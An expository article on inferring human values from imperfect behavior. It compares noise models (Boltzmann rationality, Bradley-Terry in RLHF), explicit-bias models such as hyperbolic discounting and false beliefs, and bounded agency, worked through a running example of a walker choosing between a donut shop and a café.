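# Inferring human values from imperfect behavior: noise, explicit biases and bounded agency

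## The problem of learning values from people who make mistakes

Value inference means working out what someone wants from observations of what they do. Economists do it when they estimate from job choices how much pay people would give up for shorter hours, and so do designers of websites that pick a visitor's next article based on the ones they read before. Value inference matters more with artificial intelligence. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, argue that people can delegate real choices to a machine only if it acts reliably on their preferences. People find it hard to write those preferences down for any complex domain, so the machine should learn them.

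Asking people what they value does not solve the problem. In slides for a talk on the same paper, Evans and colleagues note that people act on preferences they could not report in numbers, such as when they drive a car or plan a vacation in detail. According to *What are biases anyway*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), inferring preferences from actions means assuming that the person is fully rational, while inferring them from statements means assuming that the statements are accurate.

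Few researchers working on this problem believe that people always choose what best serves their values. People forget, misjudge, give in to temptation and run out of time to think. Researchers disagree about what to assume instead, and the choice matters because an observer who doesn't allow for a mistake will count it as part of what the person wants.

### A walk to lunch

Suppose a person walks to lunch along a street with a donut shop two steps from the start and a vegetarian café three steps further on. The donut gives +10 immediately and −10 one step later, when the person feels sluggish. The café meal gives −10 immediately, because the person finds the food dull, and +20 one step later, when the afternoon goes well. The person stops for the donut on eight of ten walks.

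| Step | Stops for the donut | Walks on to the café |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +10 | 0 |
| 3 | −10 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | −10 |
| 6 | 0 | +20 |
| Total | 0 | 10 |

Researchers usually describe such a situation as a Markov decision process. In the online book *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) build one from four parts. The *states* are the situations the person can be in. In this example, a state includes the person's place on the street, what they have eaten and how long ago. The *actions* are the choices open in each state. At the donut shop, the person can go in or keep walking. A *transition function* gives the state that follows each action, or the probability of each possible next state if chance plays a part. The *reward* is the number for a single step, such as the +10 for biting into the donut. "Markov" refers to the simplifying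 assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the person got there, so the state has to include the donut eaten a moment ago.

A *utility function* assigns a number to a whole outcome or history, representing how much the person wants it. In this example it adds up the rewards, so the donut lunch comes to 0 and the café lunch to 10. These totals are undiscounted, so a reward counts the same whether it arrives now or later. When the outcome is uncertain, the relevant quantity is *expected* utility, the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability. If the café closed without warning one day in five, and a wasted walk were worth 0, walking past the donut shop would have an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8, still higher than the donut's 0.

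A *policy* is a rule for what the person does in every state, or how likely they are to take each action. The lunch walker's policy is roughly "at the donut shop, go in with probability 0.8; otherwise carry on and eat at the café." It also covers situations that never came up, such as finding the café shut, so ten walks reveal the policy only for the states the walker reached.

In their slides, Evans and colleagues give a reason to infer the utility function rather than only predict the policy. The utility function is the lasting cause of behavior, while the policy is an effect that also depends on circumstances. If the café moved next door to the office, the old policy would be of little use, but a helper who knew the utility function could still book the right table.

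### Running the model backwards

The observer sees the walks but none of the numbers in the table. Inferring the numbers from the walks requires a *behavioral model*, an assumed link from a person's utility function to their actions. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, distinguish two directions in which such a link can be used. A forward model predicts actions from beliefs and goals, while an inverse model infers beliefs and goals from actions, usually with a forward model as one of its components.

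The standard tool for the reversal is Bayes' rule:

P(U | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | U) P(U)

Here U is a candidate utility function. P(U) is the prior, the probability the observer gave that candidate before seeing any behavior. P(behavior | U) is the likelihood, the probability that a person with that utility function would act as this person did, and it comes from the behavioral model. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the candidate given what the person did. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer calculates the right-hand side for every candidate and then rescales the results to add up to one. When the behavioral model describes how an agent plans, the procedure is called inverse planning.

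Suppose the observer considers only two utility functions, one that ranks the donut higher and one that ranks the café higher, and initially thinks them equally likely. Suppose the observer also assumes that people take the option they prefer on 80 percent of walks and slip at random on the other 20 percent. The probability of eight donuts and two café meals is then proportional to 0.8⁸ × 0.2² if the person prefers donuts, and to 0.2⁸ × 0.8² if the person prefers the café. The first number is 4⁶, or 4,096, times the second, so the observer ends up more than 99.9 percent sure that this person prefers donuts.

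Suppose the observer changes only the behavioral model, and now assumes that people who prefer the café give in at the door of the donut shop on 80 percent of walks because the smell is hard to resist. The model of donut lovers stays the same. Both candidates now give the ten walks exactly the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observer learns nothing about which lunch the person wants. The walks and the prior have not changed, so the difference comes entirely from the likelihood, which depends on the behavioral model the observer assumed.

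### Random slips and systematic errors

The 20 percent in the first calculation stood for random errors, which scatter around the better choice. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* suggests that a model of random error may suit tasks like throwing a ball or locating the source of a distant sound. A systematic error, by contrast, repeatedly departs from what serves the person's goals in a predictable direction.

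The book's main example is Fred, who smokes every day, has tried several times to quit, and still wants to. He knows the health effects and what the cravings are like, so ignorance does not explain his smoking. Random error does not explain it either, because a prediction that he will smoke tomorrow is almost always right. Evans and colleagues conclude that a model can predict such a person very well and still fail to identify what he values. Modeling Fred as a very noisy chooser would not help, because enough noise to account for his smoking would also make the model predict erratic choices in the rest of his life, where he may be careful.

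Some systematic errors come from limits that any agent would have, which the book calls cognitive bounds. For example, a visitor to a big city forgets where most of the restaurants were and takes an inefficient route back to one of them a few days later. Similarly, people can't memorize long random strings at a glance, however motivated they are. Other errors, which the book calls cognitive biases, seem easy for a simple computer to avoid but hard for many people, such as putting off an assignment until the night before while always planning to start early. The book does not claim that science has established a firm line between the two.

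An observer can correct for random slips by collecting more data. Suppose a walker prefers the café but stops for a donut by mistake on one walk in five. Ten walks could mislead the observer, though the chance of eight or more donut stops is only about one in 13,000. Because the slips are independent, the share of donut stops varies less as the number of walks increases. Over a thousand walks it will settle within a few points of 20 percent, and the preference for the café will be clear.

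Another walker also prefers the café but gives in at the door of the donut shop four times out of five. Over a thousand walks, the share of donut stops settles near 80 percent. More walks measure this habit more precisely, but the habit is the opposite of what the walker wants. Worse, an observer who uses the random-slip model becomes more confident that the walker prefers donuts as the walks accumulate. Eighty donut stops in a hundred walks raise the odds in favor of donuts from 4⁶ to 4⁶⁰, or about 10³⁶ to one.

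The book simulates a case of this sort, in which a person has about ten days to finish a task and puts it off until the last possible moment. One model assumes that people plan optimally apart from random noise. With two days left, it was almost certain under this model that the person did not care enough about the task to do it, and the probability of a last-minute finish was 0.005. A second model, which allowed for the possibility that the person gives too much weight to the present, put that probability at about 0.2. Once the person did the work, the first model's estimates changed to a person who valued the task highly but was extremely noisy, since the model had no other way to explain passing up a good option so many times in a row. The example was designed around the same bias that the second model includes, so it shows that observers can go wrong in this way about behavior as ordinary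 as leaving things late, but gives little evidence of how often real observers would.

### What does the lunch walker value?

Eight donuts in ten walks could have several explanations. The person may like donuts best. Or they may set out each day for the café and give in at the donut shop, which would be time inconsistency, a change of preference between the same two options merely because one is now closer. They may wrongly believe that the café is closed at noon. Or they may never think more than a few steps ahead, and so never take the good afternoon into account.

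Behavior that looks like a mistake may instead reflect what the person values. In an interview with Davey (2018), *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, Owain Evans describes someone who has promised to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute invitation to a party. This could be a bias, or the person could value living for the moment. Evans thinks that telling the two apart is difficult and may be impossible in general. The lunch example raises the same doubt, because anyone who treats the undiscounted totals of 10 and 0 as the person's real values has already taken a position on how much the present should count against the future.

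The lunch walk is a simplified version of an example that Evans and colleagues tested on people. The walker ate at a donut shop on two walks and at the vegetarian café on one. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the walker preferred donuts. A model that allowed for temptation assigned a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café, and 54 percent (±7 points) of fifty human judges also thought the walker preferred the café. This near-even split hardly settles the matter, but it is far from the clear preference for donuts that counting meals would suggest. The judges seem to have been influenced by the route. On the café walk, the walker took a longer way that avoided passing a donut shop, as people do when they don't trust themselves. This clue would be missing if the walker had only one street to choose from.

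There are three main views about what the observer should assume.

On the *noise view*, people mostly choose what is better for them and err at random, less often when the options differ greatly in value. The usual version, Boltzmann-rational choice, has a single number for how sharply a person favors better options. It came from mathematical psychology and econometrics and became a standard assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers rewards from behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell opened up this branch of AI in 2000.

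On the *explicit-bias view*, the observer should build particular flaws into the behavioral model, such as impatience, false belief or short planning, and then infer the flaws and the values together. This view draws largely on the research on heuristics and biases that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky led from the 1970s, and Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman implemented some of that research in working programs. Ho and Griffiths identify a drawback to this kind of accuracy: the research produced a long list of errors people make in specific situations, and it is hard to know which of them will dominate in a new one.

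The *bounded-agency view* treats a person as pursuing a goal with limited but nonzero competence, without relying on a list of biases. It scores a candidate utility function by how hard it would be for other policies to do as well as the person's under that function. This score is called the degree of agency. This version of the view comes from Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment. It builds on the older tradition of bounded rationality, which the economist Herbert Simon began in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes that tradition as covering models of effective behavior that weaken or reject the ideal of perfect rationality.

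## The noise view: people choose better options more often

Boltzmann-rational choice rests on one formula:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b))

P(a | s) is the probability that a person in state s takes action a. Q(s, a) is the value of that action, meaning the expected total reward if the person takes it now and acts as well as possible afterwards. For the lunch walker at the donut shop, going in has a value of 0 and walking on has a value of 10. The exponential turns each value into a positive weight. The denominator sums the weights of every action b available in that state, so the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the person favors better actions.

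| β | Picks the better option if it is worth 10 more | Picks the better option if it is worth 1 more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 62% |
| Limit as β → ∞ | 100% | 100% |

At β = 0 all the weights equal one and the person chooses at random. At moderate values, the person often chooses options slightly worse than the best one but rarely chooses much worse ones. In the limit as β approaches infinity, the person never errs. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) also describes negative values, at which a person favors worse options, but the noise view normally assumes that β is zero or more.

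Only differences in value affect the probabilities, since adding 100 to the value of both lunches multiplies both weights by the same amount. The probabilities also depend only on the product of β and the values. Someone with values of 0 and 10 and a β of 0.1 behaves like someone with values of 0 and 1 and a β of 1, so choices alone can't show whether a person cares a lot and chooses sloppily or cares a little and chooses carefully.

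### Two derivations

Economists usually derive the formula by adding random errors to the values. In *Derivation of the logit model*, Bierlaire writes the utility of option i as Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ, where Vᵢ is fixed and εᵢ is an error drawn independently for each option. The person chooses the option with the highest utility. The errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to model the largest of many random draws. The probability that an error is below x is exp(−exp(−βx)), and a higher β means a narrower spread.

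For option i to win with a total of u, its error must equal u − Vᵢ and every other option must come out below u. Multiplying these probabilities and adding up over all possible u gives

P(i) = ∫ β exp(−β(u − Vᵢ)) exp(−S exp(−βu)) du, where S = Σⱼ exp(βVⱼ)

Substituting t = exp(−βu) reduces this to exp(βVᵢ) times the integral of exp(−tS) from zero to infinity, which is 1/S. The result, exp(βVᵢ)/S, is the Boltzmann formula.

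*Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (McFadden, 1972) developed this kind of model for economics. Economists often interpret the error term as the part of a person's tastes that the analyst can't see. On that interpretation, a café lover who buys a donut wanted a donut that day and made no mistake. Researchers who infer values from behavior use the same mathematics but mostly treat the error term as a mistake by the person choosing.

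The other derivation has no error term. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start from the observation that finding the best option takes effort. An antelope that worked out every escape route before running would be eaten first. In their model, the agent starts with default choice probabilities p₀ and moves to new probabilities p, which maximize

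Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/p₀(a))

The first sum is expected utility. The second, the information cost, measures how far the agent has moved from its default. Ortega and Braun get the logarithm from three requirements: the cost of bringing about an event depends only on its probability, costs add up over successive steps, and less probable events cost more. Setting the derivative to zero, while keeping the probabilities summing to one, gives

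p(a) ∝ p₀(a) exp(βU(a))

If the default treats all options equally, this is again the Boltzmann formula.

In the two-lunch example, with an even default and a β of 0.1, choosing at random incurs no deliberation penalty and yields 5 on average. Always choosing the café yields 10 but incurs a penalty of 6.9, for a net of 3.1. Choosing the café 73 percent of the time yields 7.3 with a penalty of 1.1, for a net of 6.2, the highest possible. An agent that takes this penalty into account should therefore accept some bad lunches. β is an exchange rate between information and utility, and it would rise if the person had more time or found thinking easier. The noise view is therefore a theory of limited resources as well as random slips, though a very abstract one. The penalty depends only on the choice probabilities, so the theory does not describe which considerations a person skips when short of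 time.

### Noise in single actions and in whole plans

When a decision takes several steps, researchers have to decide where to put the noise. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list Boltzmann rationality as one of the three most common assumptions in the field, along with perfect optimality and maximum causal entropy. Their Boltzmann-rational agent may choose a worse action at any step, but the Q values in the formula are calculated as if it will act optimally from the next step on. An agent that follows maximum causal entropy picks the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards plus a bonus for randomness in each state. The bonus is α times the entropy of the agent's choice, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. With α = 1/β, this applies the information-cost argument at every step of the plan.

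When outcomes don't depend on chance, maximum causal entropy amounts to noise over whole trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions. The probability of a trajectory is then proportional to exp(β × its total reward). When outcomes do depend on chance, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that a person can't pick a trajectory in advance and has to choose each action after seeing what happened.

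The two assumptions can give different predictions, for example at a fork where the left path leads to one route and the right path leads to three, all four equally good. With noise in single actions, both paths have the same value, so the person goes left half the time. With noise over trajectories, each route has a probability of 25 percent, so the person goes left a quarter of the time. In this second case, the extra routes add (1/β) ln 3 to the right path's effective value.

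Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested a version of this fork on 80 online participants, excluding three who failed an attention check. One group chose between equally long left and right routes around an obstacle, and 47.5 percent went left. The other group had two additional routes on the right. A model with noise over trajectories predicted that the share going left would fall to 23 percent, but 41 percent went left. An observer using this model would have concluded that people preferred the left route to any of the others, although the two-route group's choices did not suggest such a preference.

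Bobu and colleagues' correction, called LESS, divides each trajectory's weight by a measure of how many similar trajectories there are, so that near-copies share their probability. LESS predicted 47.5 percent, which did not differ significantly from the observed 41 percent. They also collected demonstrations on a robot arm from twelve people. With one demonstration at a time and a small sample of alternative trajectories, LESS mostly gave more consistent inferences than the Boltzmann model. When they pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. LESS also requires someone to list the features that make two trajectories similar.

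### The two-option case

With two options, A and B, the formula simplifies to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the reward of each option. Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model, from work by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. It is now the standard model for training AI systems on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two responses from a language model and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, which gives each response a score, by choosing the scores that make the people's picks most probable. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) derives the formula from Gumbel errors on each person's utilities, since the difference between two such errors follows a logistic curve. It then sets the spread of the errors to one, which is the same as setting β to one.

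Milli treats other kinds of feedback the same way, as choices from a set of options that the person may never have seen listed. For example, someone who switches off a robot could have done nothing instead. Switching it off stands for a trajectory in which the robot stays where it is, and doing nothing stands for the trajectory the robot was about to follow, so the person probably prefers the first. Demonstrations, physical corrections and spoken instructions work the same way with different sets of options.

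### The case for the noise view

In *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, Dragan argues that a robot needs a starting assumption about people because it will have far too little data to search the set of all possible policies. She proposes "Humans have intent." The robot then needs to learn only the person's utility function, and it can use a planning algorithm to predict their behavior, even in places it has never seen them visit.

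The model adds only one parameter, β, to the utility function, and the calculations are often easy. When values are weighted sums of known features and β is fixed, the log-likelihood of separate choices has no false peaks, so a simple search finds the best-fitting weights. Bobu and colleagues criticize the model but list successful uses in mobile robots, self-driving cars and robot arms.

The model also allows for mistakes. If β is 0.1 and a café lunch is worth 10 more than a donut, the person still chooses the donut with a probability of 27 percent. One donut stop is therefore only weak evidence against a preference for the café, and a few café meals can outweigh it. An observer who assumed perfect choice would have to rule out that preference after a single donut.

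Supporters of the noise view also like that it leaves out psychology, so the observer has no theory of human error to get wrong. Milli formalizes this idea. Suppose the observer knows only that a person's average reward falls short of the best possible by ε. Many sets of choice probabilities fit that description. The Boltzmann formula gives the set with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, and a larger ε means a smaller β. Milli concludes that the formula describes an imperfect person without further assumptions about their choices.

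That conclusion is too strong. Spreading errors as evenly as possible implies that they have no direction of their own, and that is a substantive claim about people. If an observer knows that the smell of donuts draws people in, the principle of maximum entropy requires including that information. The result also depends on how the observer counts the options, as the fork in the path showed. The argument works better as a defense of the formula for an observer who knows nothing else about how a person goes wrong.

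### Eight donuts in ten

For the lunch walker, the best-fitting Boltzmann model reproduces the shares of eight donuts and two café meals exactly, so

exp(βV_donut) / exp(βV_café) = 8/2 = 4

β(V_donut − V_café) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

If β is 1, the donut is worth 1.39 more than the café lunch. If β is 0.1, it is worth 13.9 more. No positive β makes the café worth more. An observer who knew the café was worth 10 more and only had to estimate β would estimate it as zero, because any positive β would make café meals more common than donuts. With β at zero, the model would treat this person's choices as random, even though they are fairly predictable.

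The same thing happens with any number of options. Suppose a person makes N choices from the same set and picks option a on nₐ of them. If each option has its own free value Vₐ, the log-likelihood of the choices is

L = Σ nₐβVₐ − N ln Σ exp(βVₐ)

Its derivative with respect to Vₐ is β(nₐ − N·P(a)), which is zero when P(a) = nₐ/N. For any two options a and b, the best-fitting values therefore satisfy

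Vₐ − V_b = (1/β) ln(nₐ/n_b)

The right-hand side is positive whenever β is positive and the person chose a more often than b. The model therefore always ranks the more frequent choice higher, no matter why the person chose it more often, and changing β only changes the size of the gap.

A Bayesian observer reaches the same ranking unless the prior already favors one of the options. If two hypotheses differ only in which of options a and b has the higher value x and which has the lower value y, the one that gives x to a is more probable by a factor of exp(β(nₐ − n_b)(x − y)). This factor exceeds one whenever the person chose a more often than b.

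The proof assumes an even default, so its conclusion need not hold in Ortega and Braun's version, which allows an uneven one. If the walker stopped for a donut 95 percent of the time by default, actually stopping 80 percent of the time would suggest that they value the café more, with β(V_café − V_donut) = ln(19/4) ≈ 1.56. But the observer would need other evidence to learn the default, because a strong donut habit combined with a taste for the café fits these walks exactly as well as no habit and a taste for donuts.

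Researchers usually calculate an option's value from weights on its features, rather than fitting a separate value for each option. In Milli's example, a robot crosses a room, and three weights cover staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. The same weights apply to every route, so evidence from one decision also affects what researchers infer about the others.

This softens the result. Suppose that on twenty other days the walker orders lunch in advance and picks the café nineteen times. If the two lunches have the same values on the street as in the advance orders, the observer has 21 café choices and 9 donuts, and β(V_café − V_donut) = ln(21/9) ≈ 0.85. The model now ranks the café higher, even though the walker usually chooses the donut on the street. But it predicts café meals 70 percent of the time in both settings, which is too high for the street and too low for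 the advance orders. The ranking also depends on which choices the observer sees. If there were more than thirty walks with the same share of donuts, and no more advance orders, the model would rank the donut higher.

### Fitting β and letting it vary

Many researchers set β to one or another convenient constant. Ghosal and colleagues instead estimate it from behavior. They ask people to pursue a reward the observer already knows, such as reaching squares of a certain color on a grid, and pick the β that makes the responses most probable. They do this separately for each type of feedback, because steering a robot through a task can be much harder than saying which of two attempts was better.

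In Ghosal and colleagues' study of seven people, the controls for giving demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Fitting β improved what the system learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. In simulations, the system learned more from comparisons than from demonstrations when β was low, since an erratic person has many more ways to go wrong when choosing among all possible routes than when choosing between two. Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. However, their calibration method would miss temptation in cases like the lunch walk, because it estimates β from people trying to reach colored squares, who are unlikely to be tempted by the wrong color.

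Dragan calls β a "hacky hyperparameter" and proposes inferring it together with the utility function. A low β is then a sign that the model is missing something about the person. This helps when behavior looks erratic under every utility function the robot is considering. The inferred β would not be low for the lunch walker, because a taste for donuts explains the walks very well.

Researchers have since made β vary in several ways. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) gives each person their own β. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, makes β a function of the state, so a person can choose more carefully in some places than in others. An observer could then give less weight to choices made at the donut shop. But as long as β can't go below zero, the better option is never less likely than the worse one, so even a β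 of zero at the shop would not explain a donut rate of 80 percent. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models people who are still finding out what they like. Because a fixed β can't represent learning, its Boltzmann-rational learner acts on an estimate of the reward that improves with time.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) goes further and gives each feature of the options its own β in each question. A β of zero means the person ignored that feature when answering. This can explain the lunch walk. If the walker ignores how the afternoon will go, they compare +10 for the donut with −10 for the café meal, so the donut scores higher even though the café is better overall. The explanation works because the observer has added a psychological assumption about what the person overlooks.

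Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each human judgment. A language model estimates the probability D that the response the person chose reflects a cognitive bias, and β falls toward zero as D rises:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here β equals one half at the threshold θ, and k controls how steeply β falls. The researchers tested this on questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first piece of information. They built training data in which the biased answer won three times out of four. A model trained with a fixed β answered fewer than 2 percent of the test questions in the larger dataset correctly, down from 42.4 percent before this training. With the varying β, it scored 67.6 percent.

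The fixed-β result is what we would expect from the frequency ranking. The new method avoids it by making β depend on which answer the person gave. In the lunch example, eight donut stops with a β of 0.1 and two café meals with a β of 1 would rank the café higher. But this requires the judge to have already decided which choice is the mistake. The probabilities of the two answers also no longer add up to one, so the method is better understood as a way of discounting suspect judgments than as a model of how people choose. Horter and colleagues found that the method's success depended heavily on the judge. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognized at least 85 percent of the time, and by at most one point for the four where the judge's accuracy was below 55 percent. The biased answers were simulated, so we can't tell from the experiment how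 well the judge would do with the less obvious mistakes of real people.

### Errors that last

All the models so far draw a fresh error for each choice or each trajectory. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who can walk to work by three routes and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the observer knows that the person wants a short walk, the standard model still predicts route B on the fifth day, because in that model past actions don't help predict the next one once the observer knows the reward and the current state.

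Laidlaw and Dragan apply the noise to policies instead:

P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

Here π is a policy and J(π) is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Better policies are still more probable, but the person keeps whichever one they have, including its flaws. After seeing the person take route A for four days, the observer concludes that they probably have a policy of taking it and predicts that they will take it on the fifth day. There are too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network in which each random input produces a different policy.

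They tested the method on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens they tried, the standard Boltzmann model predicted players' next actions no better than random guessing. The policy version did nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of other people's games, even though it adapted to each player within a single game of less than three minutes. Automated partners trained with the policy version also worked better with a simulated human player than those trained with the standard model. Giving those partners a memory of the player's earlier actions made little difference, which is surprising if adapting to a player's habits is the main benefit.

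In these tests the observer already knew what the players wanted. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve the inference of unknown rewards too, but leave that for future work. A simplified lunch example suggests how the inference would change. Suppose people either always stop for a donut or always go to the café, and are four times as likely to have the habit that suits their tastes. Ten donuts in a row would then favor a taste for donuts by 4 to 1, and so would a thousand, because the first stop already reveals the habit. If people instead chose anew on each walk, with the same 4-to-1 odds, ten donuts would favor that taste by about a million to one. Treating errors as lasting therefore reduces much of the overconfidence, but the observer still concludes that the walker prefers donuts, because the model still assumes that people more often have habits that suit them.

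## The explicit-bias view: impatience and false beliefs

An observer can conclude that someone who mostly eats donuts prefers the café only by explaining why a café lover would keep stopping for donuts. In the founding work of the explicit-bias view, Evans and colleagues built two such explanations, impatience and false belief, into the behavioral model.

### A planner with flaws

Evans and colleagues start with a model of an agent that has neither impatience nor false beliefs. As in the noise view, the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), but it also takes into account the random mistakes it may make later in the plan. They then change one part of this agent at a time.

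To add impatience, they multiply a reward that is d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how impatient the agent is. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting. With k = 1 and steps of one day, the agent prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. But it prefers $110 in 31 days, which counts as $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, which counts as $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, the agent changes its mind and takes the $100. Exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward by the same fraction for every step of delay, is the only form of discounting that never produces such a change, as Skalse and Abate (2025) point out in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*.

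The expected utility of action a in state s becomes

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the agent expects to take there, and E averages over what might happen. At the moment of choice, d is zero.

The equation does not specify how the agent predicts a′. A naive agent assumes that its later self will weigh everything as it does today, so it computes a′ with a delay of d + 1. A sophisticated agent knows that its later self will give full weight to whatever is immediate at that point, so it computes a′ with a delay of zero. The two can be equally impatient and differ only in whether they foresee what they will do.

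### The lunch walk with k = 1

| Where the walker is | Donut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10/3 − 10/4 = 0.83 | −10/6 + 20/7 = 1.19 |
| One step along | 10/2 − 10/3 = 1.67 | −10/5 + 20/6 = 1.33 |
| Shop door | 10/1 − 10/2 = 5 | −10/4 + 20/5 = 1.5 |

At the start the café scores higher, so a naive walker sets out for it. One step later the order has reversed, and at the shop door the donut wins by 5 to 1.5, so the walker goes in. (At the café door, the meal would score −10 + 20/2 = 0, so the example has to assume that skipping lunch isn't an option.)

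A sophisticated walker with the same tastes knows from the start that they will end up with a donut, worth 0.83, if they take this street. This foresight doesn't help if there is no other route. Suppose a side street reaches the café without passing the donut shop but takes one step longer. Viewed from the start, a café lunch by that route is worth −10/7 + 20/8 = 1.07, so the sophisticated walker takes it. A detour of up to three extra steps would still be worthwhile. The naive walker stays on the main street, expecting to reach the café that way and get a lunch worth 1.19.

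Someone who liked donuts best wouldn't detour down a street without any, and someone who liked the café best and could easily resist donuts would take the shorter way past the shop. If someone who takes the detour also eats donuts whenever the side street is closed, neither preference alone explains all their choices, but those choices make sense if the person prefers the café and expects to be tempted by the donuts.

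A noise model can explain the detour only as a random error. When Evans and colleagues removed time inconsistency from their model, it had to explain the café walk in their three-walk example as an error too, and its predictions of later choices became vague. In the full model, lowering the prior probability of very noisy choice raised the probability of a preference for the café.

The naive walker is harder to recognize because, on a single street, an observer can't see that the walker set out for the café, so the stops look exactly like a donut lover's. Evans and colleagues avoid this problem by using a map with two branches of the same donut chain. Their naive walker ignores the nearer branch, follows the shortest path toward the café, and turns off at the other branch on the way. A donut lover would have gone to the nearer branch, and a consistent café lover would have continued to the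 café.

### Inferring tastes and flaws together

The observer doesn't know how impatient the walker is or what the walker likes, so Evans and colleagues infer both at once. They describe an agent by θ = (p, U, Y, k, β), where p is the agent's beliefs about the world, U is its utility function, and Y is its type (consistent, naive or sophisticated). They then apply Bayes' rule to combinations of these components instead of to utility functions alone.

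The prior is uniform over a limited range for each component. The agent is a short computer program, and a general-purpose inference routine computes the probability of the observed actions for every combination of values on a grid. A researcher can add another flaw by editing the program, without changing the inference routine.

The lunch walk shows why tastes and flaws have to be inferred together. Suppose the observer can tell that a naive walker set out for the café and then stopped for a donut. Suppose the observer also knows every reward except the one for the afternoon after a café meal, which was 20 in the original example.

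| k | Lowest afternoon value at which the walker sets out for the café | Highest afternoon value at which the walker still gives in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.7 | 12.0 |
| 0.5 | 15.4 | 22.0 |
| 1 | 17.5 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 19.2 | 72.9 |

In every row the café is better than the donut overall, because the afternoon is worth more than the 10 lost to dull food, but how much better depends on k. An afternoon worth 30 would fit a k of 1 but not a k of 0.5, since a mildly impatient person with that much to gain would have walked past the shop. Evans and colleagues' posterior for the naive route shows the same pattern. Unless the walker's choices are very noisy, the café must be worth more than the donut, but not so much more that the walker would have resisted the donut.

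### What human judges inferred

Evans and colleagues assumed that people are good at working out one another's preferences in simple, familiar situations, so they compared the model with human judgment. In one experiment, 120 people saw someone walk efficiently to the café twice and then take either the naive or the sophisticated route. They knew that the walker had accurate information about the restaurants. On a scale from 1 to 3, they rated four explanations that the researchers had picked from the most common ones in a pilot study. The highest-rated explanation of the naive route was that donuts had tempted the walker. For the sophisticated route, it was that the walker was avoiding temptation. Wanting variety and enjoying a long walk scored lower.

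People were less likely to explain a route by temptation when they had less information. In another experiment, 31 people explained the naive route and 40 explained the sophisticated one in their own words, without seeing earlier walks or being told what the walker knew. They favored explanations based on false beliefs or simple preferences over temptation. One person suggested that the walker hadn't known about the nearer donut shop, and another that the walker had been heading for a noodle shop and found it closed. The model also rated temptation lower here, because even an impatient walker takes these routes only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

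The three leading kinds of explanation were the same for the model and the judges, but this is weak support because there were only four kinds and one was "other." The experiments show that people readily use temptation and false belief to interpret what others do. They can't show that these interpretations are correct, because the walkers were invented and had no real values to check against. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgment is one of their priorities.

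### Walking to a closed restaurant

Suppose a person walks past the café to a noodle shop, finds it closed and comes back to the café. An observer who assumes the person knew the shop was closed has to explain the extra walking as noise or a love of exercise. Evans and colleagues instead have the agent assign a probability to each possible state of the world and update these beliefs by Bayes' rule after each observation. When the person sees the locked door, the probability they assign to the shop being open falls to almost zero, so they turn around.

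Belief and desire can substitute for each other in explaining such a walk. Say that a café lunch is worth 10, or 8 after a wasted trip to the noodle shop, and that the person thinks the shop is open with probability q. If noodles are worth N, trying the shop makes sense when

qN + 8(1 − q) > 10, or N > 8 + 2/q

Someone who is 90 percent sure that the shop is open needs to value noodles at only a little over 10 to choose this walk, while someone who is 10 percent sure needs to value them at more than 28. We can't tell these two people apart from the walk alone. If the person was certain that the shop was closed, we can learn nothing from their route about how much they like noodles.

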